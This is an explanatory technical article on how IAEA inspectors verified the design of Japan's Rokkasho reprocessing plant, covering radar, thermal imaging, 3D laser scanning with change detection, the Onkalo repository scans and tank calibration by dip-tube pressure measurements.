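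A tape measure works well for the width of a doorway or the thickness of a wall at an opening, but over long distances it sags and needs a person at each end. One person can measure a hall with a laser distance meter, which sends a beam to the opposite wall and gives the distance, typically to within a few millimetres. The meter measures only to the first surface the beam hits, so if a false wall stands in front of the real one, it gives the distance to the false wall.

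Photographs are the best record of things that concrete will later cover. A picture of the reinforcement taken the day before a pour, with a ruler in the frame and a note of the location, can settle a dispute ten years later, though it shows only what the inspector pointed the camera at. Polaroids were probably attractive because they needed no outside laboratory, so images of a sensitive plant could stay on site. However, inspectors have to compare old and new prints by eye, which is awkward. Durst and colleagues recommended that the IAEA digitize its old prints and use software to compare them.

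None of these tools can detect anything inside finished concrete. Durst and colleagues still described this capability as a future need in 2009, after Rokkasho's cells had held spent fuel.

### Radar and infrared cameras

The IAEA authorized tools for looking below surfaces at about that time. *Modern Safeguards Tools for Efficient and Effective Design Information Verification*, by Jung, Lebrun and colleagues, describes two that are relevant to walls and basements: ground-penetrating radar and infrared cameras.

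Ground-penetrating radar sends short radio pulses into the ground or a wall. Part of each pulse bounces back wherever the electrical properties change, for example at a metal pipe or an air-filled space, and the delay indicates the depth. Lower frequencies reach deeper but show less detail. The IAEA's equipment uses 250 and 500 MHz antennas.

In *Cleareye In-Ground and In-Concrete DIV Inspections*, Braatz, Tedeschi and colleagues (2012) tested how well radar and sound pulses find pipes in concrete. Their team at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States built three walls with pipes inside, two of ordinary concrete and one of high-density concrete, which contains heavy minerals or steel. The team scanned all three with its own prototype radar, and also tried a commercial radar on the ordinary walls and sound pulses on the dense one.

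| Method | Material | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-penetrating radar, best conditions | Dry sand, granite, limestone or concrete | Reaches up to 15 m | Jung and colleagues |
| Ground-penetrating radar, poor conditions | Moist or clay soil | Sometimes reaches less than 1 m | Jung and colleagues |
| Prototype radar, 0.7–4 GHz | Ordinary concrete | Finds 4 cm pipes down to 20 cm, 7.5 cm pipes down to 30 cm, and 15 cm air holes at 25 cm | Braatz and colleagues |
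| Commercial radar, 0.25–3 GHz | Ordinary concrete | Finds pipes down to about 10 cm | Braatz and colleagues |
| Prototype radar | High-density concrete | Finds nothing | Braatz and colleagues |
| Sound pulses, 54 kHz | High-density concrete | Detects 7.5 cm pipes at 8, 15 and 23 cm | Braatz and colleagues |

The figures of 15 metres and 30 centimetres are compatible because they describe different things. A low-frequency pulse may travel 15 metres through dry material and return from a large boundary, such as the roof of a chamber. Finding a narrow pipe requires a high-frequency pulse, which fades much sooner.

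Braatz and colleagues put the finest detail a radar can separate at about half a wavelength, or

detail ≈ c / (2f√ε)

where c is the speed of light, f the frequency and ε a property of the material, about 10 for concrete. For the IAEA's 500 MHz antenna this comes to 9.5 cm, and for the 250 MHz antenna to 19 cm. Two pipes closer together than that would blur into one. These antennas are better suited to finding a buried tank or room than to sorting out the pipes in a wall.

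Reinforcement also interferes with scanning. In one test wall, the prototype found a wide pipe 30 cm deep from the side without steel bars, but missed a similar pipe at that depth when it scanned through a grid of them. The bars were about 1.3 cm thick and 30 cm apart, and a real shielding wall would contain much more steel. Such a wall would also often be a metre or more thick, so even the prototype could examine only the outer part from each side.

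The sound method looked promising in dense concrete. A plain wall 30 cm thick returned an echo from its far face after 218 microseconds, and this echo disappeared where a pipe was in the way. A missing echo indicates that something is in the wall but does not identify it.

Braatz and colleagues also buried objects in sand with about 5% moisture and looked for them with three radars. All three found most of the objects, but each missed at least one. The laboratory's own system missed an empty plastic pipe 60 cm wide at a depth of 1.5 metres. A 100 MHz commercial unit missed a steel barrel at 3 metres, which the team blamed on clutter near the surface and interference from radio towers. Rokkasho has a wet, snowy climate, so radar would probably do worse there. According to Durst and colleagues, the IAEA's early radar was heavy, needed a trained technician and produced flat images that were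 hard to interpret.

Infrared cameras record surface temperature. The model Jung and colleagues describe can distinguish differences of 0.1 °C at around 30 °C and can reveal warm pipes behind a wall. Different parts of a structure also warm and cool at different rates, so one of their pictures, taken at the end of a sunny afternoon, shows the outlines of slabs and walls.

The thickness of the concrete limits what a thermal camera can detect. The time heat takes to spread through a wall grows with the square of the distance, from roughly three hours for 10 cm to more than a week for a metre. An afternoon of sun can therefore reveal a bricked-up doorway in a thin wall, but not a pipe in the middle of a thick one. During construction, a pipe with nothing flowing through it also soon reaches the temperature of the surrounding concrete, so the camera cannot detect it.

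## Checking pipes and equipment inside the process cells

Most of a reprocessing plant's pipes run in the open across the cells rather than buried in concrete, so an inspector can follow them by eye until the operator closes the cell. Ehinger and Johnson report that the IAEA used a ranking to choose the critical pipe runs at Rokkasho, then traced and documented them.

### Following a pipe from vessel to vessel

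An inspector tracing a pipe run starts at a vessel and counts its nozzles, the short stubs where pipes join it. The count should match the vessel's fabrication drawing. The inspector then follows each pipe with the piping drawing in hand, noting the diameter and every valve and branch, until the pipe reaches another vessel or leaves the cell through a penetration in the wall. If it leaves the cell, someone has to find the same pipe on the other side and continue tracing it.

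Counting a pipe's ends helps the inspector catch a missed branch. A pipe without branches has two ends, and each T-junction adds one more, so a run with three junctions should have five ends, or three if two of its branches rejoin. If the inspector has found four, they have yet to trace at least one branch to its end.

Suppose the drawings show a line from a plutonium tank to an evaporator, with one junction where a flushing line comes in. In the cell, the inspector finds a second junction that leads to a short, capped stub. The fitters may have added it to drain the line during tests. But nobody can inspect the cap once the cell is closed, so the inspector should ask what the stub is for and request a corrected drawing, or have the operator remove the stub.

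Inspectors also compare the number, size and arrangement of the vessels with the layout and installation drawings. The sizes show roughly how much the plant could process.

A pipe's material can be a clue to its use, but inspectors can't identify the material from the pipe's shape and position. Jung and colleagues describe a portable X-ray instrument that identifies most alloys in seconds. It irradiates the metal and measures the energies of the X-rays the metal emits, which differ by element. If the drawings labelled a pipe as carrying cooling water, but it was made of an expensive alloy that resists hot nitric acid, the inspector would have good reason to ask the operator why.

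The instrument measures only the surface, and its results are approximate. For a brass sample with 59% copper and 40% zinc, it measured 63.7% and 37.5%. It also found 0.26% iron where the true figure was 0.0004%. It is accurate enough to tell brass from steel, but not to detect small differences in composition. Jung and colleagues do not mention its use at Rokkasho.

### Why hand sketches failed

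The hand tools that worked well for walls and doorways were not enough in a cell full of pipes, which has far more detail than anyone can draw.

In a cell with 200 straight lengths of pipe, an inspector would need 1,200 measurements to record the position of every pipe, with three coordinates for each end. At one measurement a minute, the work would take 20 hours, and a 1% error rate would leave 12 wrong numbers in the record. The inspector would also need a ladder to reach many of the pipes.

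Another weakness of a sketch is that it shows only what the inspector thought worth drawing. If a branch is missing, a colleague checking three years later cannot tell from the sketch whether the branch was absent or the inspector left it out. IAEA inspectors change jobs often, so the colleague may have nobody to ask.

The IAEA's project office for Rokkasho therefore asked the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) in Ispra, Italy, for a better tool. The JRC created the three-dimensional laser range finder by adapting a commercial laser scanner from the German company Zoller + Fröhlich and writing software for it. A first prototype was ready in 2002, six years after inspectors started regular checks on site and four years before JNFL began testing the process with spent fuel.

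### How the scanner measures distance

The scanner emits an infrared beam and calculates the distance to a surface from the reflected light. Durst and colleagues call this a "time correlated reflection", which suggests that the instrument times a pulse of light. The manufacturer's scanner at the time was the IMAGER 5003, which matches the JRC's first model in date and range and was very probably the instrument inside it. *Realistic 3D Reconstruction*, by Abmayr, Härtl and colleagues, gives the manufacturer's more precise account, which is that the IMAGER 5003 measures a shift in phase. Schulz and Ingensand (2004), in *Terrestrial Laser Scanning*, call it the first laser scanner to do so.

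The scanner makes the brightness of the beam rise and fall in a regular wave. The returning wave lags behind the outgoing one, and the lag gives the distance:

distance = (lag / 360°) × (wavelength / 2)

The wavelength in the formula is that of the brightness pattern, not of the light itself. The formula halves it because the light travels to the surface and back. With a wavelength of 100 metres, for example, a lag of 72° means the surface is 10 metres away.

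A surface 60 metres away would produce the same lag, because the wave would have gone through one complete extra cycle. So a 100-metre wave can only measure distances up to 50 metres. It is also too long for fine measurements, since a millimetre changes the lag by 0.007°. A second wave, 10 metres long, would be more precise, because a millimetre changes its lag ten times as much. The long wave can then be used to work out how many complete cycles the short one has gone through. These wavelengths are examples, but the IMAGER 5003 did put two waves on its beam at once.

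Bucksch, Lindenbergh and van Ree contrast this method with that of pulse scanners, which time a flash of light, and note the high speed of phase-based instruments. (Neither type relies on the Doppler effect, which would show how fast a surface was moving and would give zero for every tank in the plant.)

### How small a pipe it can record

A rotating mirror sweeps the beam through a vertical circle while the instrument turns slowly on its base, so the scanner covers everything except a cone below the tripod. Abmayr and colleagues report that, in the most popular setting for industrial sites, the scanner measures 10,000 points per full turn in each direction and takes a little over three minutes per scan. The scanner needs no lighting, which is useful in an unfinished cell.

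Ten thousand points per turn means one every 0.036°. The gap between neighbouring points on a surface facing the scanner is

gap = distance × step in degrees × π/180

At 10 metres the gap between points is 6.3 mm, so the scanner records about four points each time its beam crosses a pipe 25 mm wide. It also has a quick preview setting with 1,250 points per turn and a fine one with 20,000. The table gives the gap for each setting, with the number of points across a 25 mm pipe in brackets.

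| Distance | Preview (1,250 points) | Standard (10,000 points) | Finest (20,000 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 25 mm (1) | 3.1 mm (8) | 1.6 mm (16) |
| 10 m | 50 mm (0.5) | 6.3 mm (4) | 3.1 mm (8) |
| 25 m | 126 mm (0.2) | 16 mm (1.6) | 7.9 mm (3.2) |
| 50 m | 251 mm (0.1) | 31 mm (0.8) | 16 mm (1.6) |

Where the number of points is below one, some sweeps miss the pipe, and a pipe that runs parallel to the sweeps could fall between two of them along its entire length. Even with four points, some may be inaccurate, because at the edge of a pipe part of the beam hits the pipe and part hits the wall behind, and the scanner may report a distance in between.

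Durst and colleagues give the scanner's range as 50 metres at first and 80 metres later. Few cells are likely to be longer than that, but the table suggests that it was much less useful for small pipes near the limit of its range.

The reported accuracy of about 1 mm seems optimistic for long distances, since the specification of the IMAGER 5003 laser scanner allowed an error of up to 6.5 mm at 25 metres. For a vessel a few metres away, an error of a millimetre or two is plausible.

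### From separate scans to one model

A single scan can't cover a whole cell, because the beam stops at the first solid object it hits. A pipe 10 cm wide and 2 metres from the scanner casts a shadow 50 cm wide on a wall 10 metres from the scanner. If the inspector moves the scanner half a metre to the side, the shadow moves by 2 metres, and a second scan covers the missing strip. A bundle of pipes several rows deep is harder to scan, because the beam may reach only the outer rows from anywhere a tripod can stand. At Rokkasho, inspectors placed the scanner in several corners of the most crowded cells.

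Each scan records positions relative to the scanner, so the inspectors had to merge the scans into a single set of coordinates. Surveyors often do this with targets. Abmayr and colleagues describe chessboard patterns of 10 by 20 cm, whose centres the software can locate very precisely. If two scans share three targets that are not in a straight line, the targets' positions determine how the scans fit together.

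The inspectors at Rokkasho seem to have relied more on notes of where the scanner had stood and on the operator's installation drawings. According to Durst and colleagues, merging the scans took considerable time and was harder than expected. Even if one scan is rotated by only a tenth of a degree relative to another, a pipe 10 metres away appears in two places 17 mm apart.

Inspectors compared the merged model with the drawings on a workstation in their office at the plant. They could measure the diameter of a pipe or the height of a tank, and follow a pipe run without climbing over anything. For example, a cylindrical tank that measures 1.00 metre across and 3.00 metres high can hold at most 2.36 cubic metres, and a 5 mm error in the diameter would change this by only 1%. If the declared volume is 1.5 cubic metres, the difference needs an explanation.

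The inspectors still made this comparison by eye. Jung and colleagues point out that software can compare a scan directly with a computer model of the design if the operator supplies one. With paper drawings, someone has to decide whether the scanned pipe is the one shown in the drawing, which takes training in engineering drawings that many inspectors lacked.

The scanner also measures only outer surfaces, so inspectors still had to check the inside of a vessel by eye, with a camera and a sketch pad, before the fitters closed it.

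### Detecting later changes

Once inspectors have verified a room, its merged scan becomes the reference model. Jung and colleagues advise making this scan at the highest resolution and from as many positions as necessary, because every later comparison depends on it. When inspectors return and scan the room again, they can put the scanner in a different place or even use a different make of scanner, since the software aligns the new scan with the model.

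The software then calculates how far each part of the new scan lies from the reference model. In its simplest form, the distance for a point p is

d(p) = the smallest distance from p to any point of the reference model

If d(p) is larger than a threshold the inspector sets, the software colours the point red. It also logs the location and size of each changed area, which the inspector must then investigate. A new pipe in the middle of a cell is easy to detect because its points lie far from anything in the model.

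Durst and colleagues say that the software highlights changes of 1 cm or less. The best threshold depends on the errors in the scans and in their alignment. If each of the two scans has a standard error of 2 mm and aligning them adds another 2 mm, the combined standard error is √(2² + 2² + 2²), or about 3.5 mm. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 0.4% of the points will exceed a threshold of 1 cm by chance, which is about 400,000 red dots in a scan of 100 million points. A threshold of 2 cm would produce about one.

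The 1 cm threshold is still usable because chance errors are mostly scattered, while a real pipe shows up as a continuous patch. If the inspector lowered it much further, these errors would fill the screen with red.

Some important changes would fall below this detection threshold. Replacing a 25 mm pipe with a 40 mm pipe on the same centre line would move the surface by only 7.5 mm, although the new pipe would have more than two and a half times the cross-section. A 6 mm tube fixed flat against a wall would also go undetected.

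A missing pipe can also escape notice. If someone removes a pipe, the new scan shows the wall behind it. If the reference model already includes that part of the wall, from a scan taken at another angle, the new points match the model. To detect the removal, the software must also look for parts of the model that have no counterpart in the new scan. Jung and colleagues describe only checking the new scan against the model. This is probably the less serious gap for finding a secret outlet, since a diverter is more likely to add a pipe than remove one.

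Breckon and Fisher, in *Environment Authentication through 3D Structural Analysis*, tested a different approach at the University of Edinburgh, partly intended for nuclear safeguards. Their software sorts the points into surfaces, matches these with the surfaces of a stored model, and labels any left unmatched as moved, reshaped, missing or new. They built scale models of simple industrial rooms and made 102 changes to them. The software found 87% of the changes, including a false wall in front of the real one and a sealed doorway. It did worse with surfaces largely hidden from view and with flat surfaces that had slid slightly within their own plane.

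So it missed about one change in eight, in tidy rooms with few objects. A real process cell has many more hidden surfaces. The JRC's software works differently, so the result doesn't apply to it directly, but neither Durst and colleagues nor Jung and colleagues report a comparable success rate for Rokkasho.

Jung and colleagues, who include two of the JRC's developers, are more confident. They write that the system can detect "any structural change, even minor", if the model is accurate and complete. The model was accurate enough for most purposes, but inspectors found that making it complete was much harder when they took the scanner into the cells.

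### What went wrong in the cells

Contractors worked at Rokkasho around the clock, and inspectors often arrived to find a cell still full of scaffolding and tarpaulins, which blocked the scanner's beam. If they scanned anyway, the model would have gaps, and the next scan would show the scaffolding's removal as a change to the cell. If they waited too long, the cell might be closed before they could scan it. They depended on JNFL's safeguards coordination team to tell them when a cell was clear.

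Even in a clear cell, tightly packed equipment left gaps in the scans. Durst and colleagues argue that an incomplete scan was still more detailed than anything an inspector could draw. This is a fair reason to replace sketches with scans, but the gaps mattered because someone who wanted to hide a pipe would put it behind the others. Inspectors therefore had to record which parts of a cell the scans had missed and examine those by hand.

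Poor notes caused more trouble. If an inspector did not record where the scanner had stood, the scan could be very difficult to interpret, and nobody might notice until someone tried to merge the scans in the office. By then, a contractor could have put the scaffolding back.

The first model, the Mark-I, was also awkward to use. It was heavy, needed a 16 kg battery, and recorded its data on a laptop that was prone to connection and start-up faults. In 2008, two years after the tests with spent fuel began, the JRC and the manufacturer released a Mark-II that was supposed to fix these problems.

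In 2009 the IAEA had three scanners, all Mark-I. One stayed permanently at Rokkasho, and inspectors did not take it to the plutonium plant at Tokai. About 40 of some 250 inspectors had learned to use the instrument, and about ten of those had already left the agency. Durst and colleagues recommended upgrading the three scanners for $150,000, buying three more for $600,000 and training more inspectors for $100,000. The $850,000 total was small for an agency inspecting more than 900 nuclear facilities and other locations.

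### Scans that could not leave the plant

Besides money, the sensitivity of the scans was an obstacle. The scanner records how far away each point is and how brightly it reflects the beam, so a scan looks much like a black-and-white photograph but also contains the dimensions of everything in view. This makes it as sensitive as the operator's drawings.

The Japanese authorities and JNFL were careful to keep inspectors from taking hard disks of scans back to Vienna. The inspectors merged and checked all the scans in their office at the site. This protected the design, but a specialist at headquarters could not help with a difficult scan or give a second opinion on a suspicious pipe without travelling to northern Japan.

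Durst and colleagues suspect that worries about the data may be the main reason the IAEA didn't use its scanners more widely. They wanted the agency, its member states and the operators to agree on rules for handling such files. One compromise would be to keep the scans at the plant and send out only the log of changes. The log, a list of coordinates, would reveal far less than a full model, but headquarters would have to trust that staff on site had chosen a sensible threshold.

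The Mark-II could store earlier scans in its computer, so an inspector could carry the reference model into the cell and check against it there. But the operator and the national authority would have to approve loading the files each time.

### Ten years of scanning at Onkalo

The longest published record of the method comes from Onkalo, Finland's underground repository for spent nuclear fuel. Inspectors there use it to check for undeclared tunnels and chambers. *A Decade of 3D Laser Scanning for Design Information Verification* (Sanchez-Belenguer, Wolfart and colleagues, 2025) reviews the checks since 2014. Staff of the IAEA, the JRC and the European Commission's energy department wrote the paper together.

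After the builders excavate each section of tunnel, inspectors scan it with a precise scanner on a fixed stand and add the scan to the reference model. For later checks, they walk through the tunnel with a mobile scanner that measures as they move, and software compares its data with the model.

The JRC had begun using its scanners without a tripod well before this. By 2009 it had mounted one on a vehicle and mapped the outside of the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna. Durst and colleagues thought a vehicle-mounted scanner could record the pipes and ducts between buildings on a nuclear site, as well as the shallow dips in the soil above buried ones. The IAEA had not yet bought one.

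The mobile scanner at Onkalo fits in a backpack. Euronews (2018) reports that its head spins ten times and takes more than half a million measurements each second, with an accuracy of 2 cm. A moving scanner has to work out its own position, and small errors can add up over a long walk. Matching the surroundings to a reference model limits this error. In 2018 the JRC's system still needed such a model to find its position.

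Scanning speed matters because the site is large. World Nuclear News' *First five disposal tunnels excavated at Finnish repository* describes a plan for about 100 disposal tunnels, totalling 35 km, to be dug over a century. If inspectors set up a fixed scanner every 20 metres and each scan took five minutes, they would need 1,750 scans and 146 hours, not counting the time to move the tripod. Someone walking at 3 km an hour with a backpack scanner could cover the same distance in about 12 hours.

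At Onkalo, Finland's spent fuel repository, inspectors have to finish before the operator closes the space, as at Rokkasho. Posiva, which is building Onkalo, will fill each tunnel with clay after placing the fuel canisters in it. Finland's nuclear safety authority had given the repository a favourable safety assessment by August 2026, according to Nuclear News' *Onkalo SNF repository passes safety assessment* (2026), but Posiva was still waiting for its operating licence.

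At Onkalo, inspectors have kept a reference model up to date through more than ten years of construction, which suggests that this could work for other large projects built in stages. However, a tunnel is much easier to scan than a process cell. The disposal tunnels are about 3.5 metres wide and 4.5 metres high, with little in them to block the beam. An error of 2 cm doesn't matter when inspectors are looking for a new side tunnel, but it is nearly the width of a 25 mm pipe. To check the pipes in a cell, inspectors would still need a fixed scanner, several scanning positions in each room, and an operator willing to clear away the scaffolding first.

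## Checking the tanks by filling and measuring them

A laser scan records only the outside of a tank, so it gives only an upper limit on how much solution fits inside. A cylinder 1 metre across and 3 metres high has an outside volume of 2.36 cubic metres, but it holds 2.25 cubic metres if its walls are 1 cm thick. The tank might also be ring-shaped, with a core that no liquid can enter. Designers often choose this shape for plutonium tanks because plutonium solution in a compact volume could start a nuclear chain reaction. If the core were 80 cm wide, the tank would look the same from the side but hold less than 0.85 cubic metres.

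ISO's *Nuclear fuel technology* (2007), the international standard for measuring nuclear process tanks, treats volumes calculated from drawings as too inaccurate for safeguards, even though the drawings show the walls, the core and any heating coils or stirrers.

The operator calibrates the tank by adding known amounts of liquid and measuring the level, and needs the result for its own nuclear material accounting. Inspectors at Rokkasho took part because calibration also checks whether the tank matches its design. If something inside the tank differs from the drawings, the level rises faster or slower than they predict as liquid is added.

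### Reading the level through a tube of air

Once a cell is closed, nobody can look into a tank, so the operator measures the depth of the liquid with dip tubes. A dip tube is an open pipe, less than 15 mm wide, that runs from the top of the tank almost to the bottom. Air flows slowly down it and bubbles out at the tip. The air can escape only when its pressure matches that of the liquid there, so a gauge outside the cell can measure this pressure without touching the solution. Another tube ends above the surface and transmits the air pressure in the tank. The difference between the two comes from the liquid alone:

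pressure difference = density × gravity × depth

A 2-metre depth of solution with a density of 1,300 kg/m³ produces a pressure of 1,300 × 9.81 × 2, or about 25.5 kPa, a quarter of atmospheric pressure.

The operator has to know the solution's density to calculate its depth from the pressure. Two metres of water would produce only 19.6 kPa, so someone who mistook the solution for water would calculate a depth of 2.6 metres. A third tube, which ends a known distance above the lowest one, lets the operator measure the density. If the gap is 20 cm and the pressures at the two tips differ by 2.55 kPa, dividing that difference by gravitational acceleration and the gap gives 1,300 kg/m³.

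ISO considers a gauge good enough for safeguards if it can distinguish pressures 1 to 2 pascals apart. An error of 2 pascals is 0.008% of a 25.5 kPa depth reading but 0.08% of a 2.55 kPa density reading, so density is harder to measure well. The operator at West Valley had read the pressure from columns of water, in which one millimetre corresponds to about 10 pascals. Ehinger and Johnson credit an American-led programme at Tokai with introducing much more accurate electronic gauges.

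### A calibration at Tokai

*Volume Measurement System for Plutonium Nitrate Solution and its Uncertainty* (Hosoma, 2010) describes how the operator at Tokai calibrated a tank in 1982 in front of inspectors. The tank is in a building where the operator turns plutonium solution into powder. It is ring-shaped and holds 300 litres at its nominal level of 1.2 metres. A normal batch contains 55 kg of plutonium, or nearly seven significant quantities.

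The operator and the inspectors agreed on the main steps beforehand. Both looked through a hole in the top to check that the tank was empty, which was possible only because construction was just finishing. The operator had put about 350 litres of purified water into containers the day before so that the water's temperature would settle. The operator set the valves as in normal use, so that the pipes inside the tank would hold the usual amount of liquid, and wetted the feed line, which would otherwise have retained some of the first portion.

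Then the operator weighed a container of water on a balance accurate to 10 grams in 100 kg, pumped a little of the water into the tank and weighed the container again. Before each weighing they disconnected the pump's cable and hose, because even a hanging cable slightly changes the force on the balance. After each addition they waited for the last drops to roll across the bottom of the tank, then read the pressures and the temperature. They continued until the water was above the nominal level, and repeated the procedure three times.

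ISO advises at least 50 additions of liquid in a run of about 12 hours, which leaves at most about 14 minutes for each.

The result is a list of levels and volumes, to which the operator fits an equation:

V(H) = V₀ + ∫ A(h) dh, from H₀ to H

V(H) is the volume when the liquid stands at level H. A(h) is the free area at height h, which is the tank's cross-section minus the area that coils and supports take up. V₀ is the volume of the "heel", the liquid left when the operator empties the tank, and H₀ is its level. The dip tubes can't measure the heel directly, so it is best to determine it on the first run, when the tank starts dry.

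In a tank with straight sides, A is constant and the volume increases linearly with the level. Where a coil begins or the floor slopes, A changes, so the operator divides the tank into sections and fits a separate polynomial to each. The polynomials for the Tokai tank are of third degree or lower. They differ from the measured volumes by less than 0.15 litres anywhere in the tank, and by less than 0.04 litres at the nominal level.

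### Comparing the inside of the tank with its drawings

For the accounts the operator needs the total volume, but inspectors checking the design can learn more from how fast the level rises. Adding a mass m of water raises the level by m / (density × A). The pressure rises by density × gravity × that amount, so the density cancels out:

free area = mass added × gravity / rise in pressure

Here is an invented example in which each addition is 40 kg of water:

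| Part of the tank | Rise in pressure per addition | Free area from calibration | Free area from drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 491 Pa | 0.80 m² | 0.80 m² |
| Middle | 516 Pa | 0.76 m² | 0.76 m² (heating coil) |
| Upper | 436 Pa | 0.90 m² | 0.80 m² |

The coil accounts for the smaller area in the middle, but nothing in the drawings explains the extra 0.10 m² at the top. Some of the water must be going into a space connected to the tank, perhaps a side vessel. If the extra area continues over a metre of height, that space holds 100 litres, enough for 20 kg of plutonium at 200 grams per litre.

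The operator at Tokai made such a comparison, using the readings to work out the heights at which the tank's cross-section changed and checking these against the drawings.

Calibration detects only spaces that the water can reach, so it misses a branch behind a closed valve. It also misses narrow pipes. A vertical pipe with a 2.5 cm bore would add 5 cm² to the free area, or 0.06% of 0.80 m², while the drawings could easily be off by 1%. Inspectors still have to trace the lines in the cell by eye to find such a pipe.

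### Deciding which calibrations to attend

JNFL had to calibrate hundreds of vessels. Slightly fewer than 100 of them concerned the IAEA, but Ehinger and Johnson still call the work "cumbersome, slow, and resource intensive". If inspectors had attended three 12-hour runs for each of 100 vessels, they would have needed 3,600 hours, or 150 days around the clock. Small tanks take less time, but inspectors also had cells to scan and pipes to trace, so they divided the vessels into three classes.

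For the least important vessels, the IAEA derived its own equations from the operator's measurements. This would reveal a mistake in the operator's calculations but not a false measurement. If the operator recorded every addition as 0.5% smaller than it was, the IAEA's equation would understate the volume by the same 0.5%.

For more important vessels, inspectors witnessed at least one run and recorded the data themselves. An operator could still falsify the runs that inspectors did not witness, but the false results would not match those from the witnessed run.

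Inspectors followed three complete runs for the most important vessels. Three runs show how well the results repeat, and averaging them reduces random error by a factor of about 1.7. Averaging does not reduce an error common to all three, such as a balance that always reads low. Inspectors have to check for such an error separately, for example by having the operator weigh standard weights, as it did at Tokai.

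The input and output accountancy vessels almost certainly belonged to the top class, because nearly all the plant's plutonium passes through them. If such a vessel's volume readings were always 0.5% too low, the error on 8,000 kg of plutonium a year would be 40 kg, or five significant quantities.

Biases of this size can arise from ordinary physics, without any cheating. Hosoma calculated several for typical conditions at Tokai. The right-hand column applies the same percentages to Rokkasho's upper figure to show the effect of leaving the biases uncorrected.

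| Cause | Size at Tokai | Share of 8,000 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Solution expands or shrinks when the laboratory analyses it at a temperature 6 °C from that of the tank | 0.42% | 34 kg |
| Air in the tubes has weight, and the gauge is 11 m above the tank | 0.13% | 10 kg |
| Tank expands when the solution is 16 °C warmer than the calibration water | 0.08% | 6 kg |
| Bubbles need more pressure to form in plutonium solution than in water | 0.05% | 4 kg |

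From the start, the operator at Tokai corrected for the expansion of the solution and the weight of the air. Expansion of the tank makes the volume look too small and the bubbles make it look too large, so these errors partly cancel.

Hosoma found that, with such corrections and regular maintenance, the system at Tokai kept its systematic error below 0.1% and its random error below 0.15% for more than 15 years. These limits are half the international target values of 0.2% and 0.3%. This is very accurate for an industrial plant, but 0.1% of 8,000 kg is 8 kg, so one significant quantity a year could still go undetected.

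### A fault that the copy did not reveal

The designers took unusual care with the input accountancy vessel, where the plant's plutonium accounting begins. Ehinger and Johnson report that before the vessel was installed, the Japanese side built an exact copy at a demonstration facility to learn how it would operate and how well they could measure its contents.

A Japanese project called LASTAC, which tested a tank for large-scale reprocessing, may have used this copy. Hosoma says the project's results support the usual correction for a warm tank, which assumes that the metal expands equally in all directions.

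The real vessel nevertheless had a serious fault. Sheaths around its dip tubes kept them steady while the operator mixed the solution. Cold commissioning showed that air from the tubes was collecting under the sheaths and making the pressure readings wrong. The IAEA asked for a change, and JNFL had to cut the sheaths away, which was very expensive and caused a long delay.

The gauge on a dip tube responds to the depth at which the air meets the liquid. Normally this is at the tip, but a pocket of trapped air can move the boundary up or down. In a solution of 1,300 kg/m³, a shift of 1 cm changes the pressure by 128 pascals, or 0.5% of the reading at a depth of 2 metres. This is the same bias that came to 40 kg a year in the earlier sum. (The actual size of the error at Rokkasho may have been quite different.)

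If the pocket never changed, it would do little harm, because the calibration would already include its effect. But trapped air is likely to build up and escape again, and it may behave differently in dense acid than in the water used for calibration. Hosoma found that even free bubbles had an effect on the pressure that was, on average, 8 pascals greater in plutonium solution than in water.

A fault like this should be easier to notice in the density reading than in the depth reading. If the tips of two tubes are 20 cm apart and trapped air shifts the boundary at one of them by 1 cm, the measured density of water in the tank will be 5% too high or too low. The density of water is well known, so a 5% error would be obvious. But if the air shifted both boundaries equally, the density reading would still be correct.

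Ehinger and Johnson don't explain why tests on the copy failed to reveal the problem. Perhaps the testers used a different air flow, or the copy was less exact than its builders thought. In their later paper, Johnson and Ehinger still strongly encourage building such copies, but want the IAEA and the state authorities to take an active part in verifying the test results. That seems sensible, since inspectors' later monitoring of the plant depends on the same kind of reading, and they would have had their own reasons to look closely at the dip tubes.

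JNFL was fortunate to find the fault during cold commissioning, when workers could still enter the cell. If JNFL had found it after starting to dissolve spent fuel in the 2006 tests, the company would have had to cut the sheaths remotely in a highly radioactive vessel or accept the error.

### Repeating the measurement years later

For the first calibrations at Rokkasho, workers often set up the measuring vessels inside the cells and ran the liquid straight into the tanks. They can't do this now that the cells are closed. Ehinger and Johnson expect workers to add liquid from accessible aisles in the future, through lines that may not have been part of the original calibration.

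This makes the results harder to compare. A pipe 30 metres long with a 25 mm bore holds almost 15 litres, and some of that may not drain. If 1 litre stays in the pipe to a 300-litre tank, the calibration is wrong by 0.3% when the tank is full. Inspectors also can't look inside the tank to confirm that it is empty and clean before the operator starts.

Hosoma explains that pure water is unsuitable once a tank has held plutonium, because the residue can form polymers when there is too little acid. The operator at Tokai uses dilute nitric acid instead, and has to measure its density.

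If a new calibration differs from the original by 0.3%, someone may have altered the tank, a dip tube may have moved or partly clogged, or a litre of acid may still be in the feed line. If the operator had used the same permanently installed measuring vessel and line from the start, inspectors could largely rule out leftover acid. This is why Johnson and Ehinger recommend that operators install permanent calibration equipment before the first run. The IAEA had already learned at Tokai that it needed equipment that would last the life of the plant and that both the operator and inspectors could use.

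The record at Tokai shows how small a change repeated calibrations can detect. The operator recalibrated its tank with nitric acid almost every year and accepted differences in volume of up to 0.08%. Hosoma found an average drift of about 0.05% over the years, which a 0.3% error from a different feed line would have hidden. The drift could mean that the solution had slowly dissolved 10 to 30 micrometres of steel from the walls, but this is uncertain because the drift was within the measurement error.

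Permanent equipment can be consistently wrong, though. If the measuring vessel delivers 0.5% more than its labeled volume, the calibrations will match one another but all understate the tank's volume. Inspectors would therefore have to check the equipment against an independent standard and make sure nobody could tamper with it between runs.

Recalibrating also interrupts the process and produces a lot of waste liquid, however good the equipment is. Hosoma suggests doing it about once every five years and calls for another way to check the tanks in between.

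Rokkasho's first calibrations inside the cells date from before the spent-fuel tests of 2006. If JNFL resumes reprocessing in October 2027 as planned, those calibrations will be more than 20 years old. The tanks have stood idle for most of that time, so they have probably corroded only slightly. But JNFL has done years of safety work on the plant's pipes, which is a good reason to recalibrate at least the most important tanks before the next fuel goes in.

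## Keeping the findings valid after the cells are closed

An inspector who traces a pipe in a process cell learns only where it runs that day. Contractors at Rokkasho worked around the clock, which gave them about 90 eight-hour shifts between monthly inspections, and a fitter could probably weld a branch onto a small pipe in a single shift. Johnson and Ehinger describe preserving the inspectors' results and making sure that nobody changed the plant afterwards as the biggest challenge in verifying the design.

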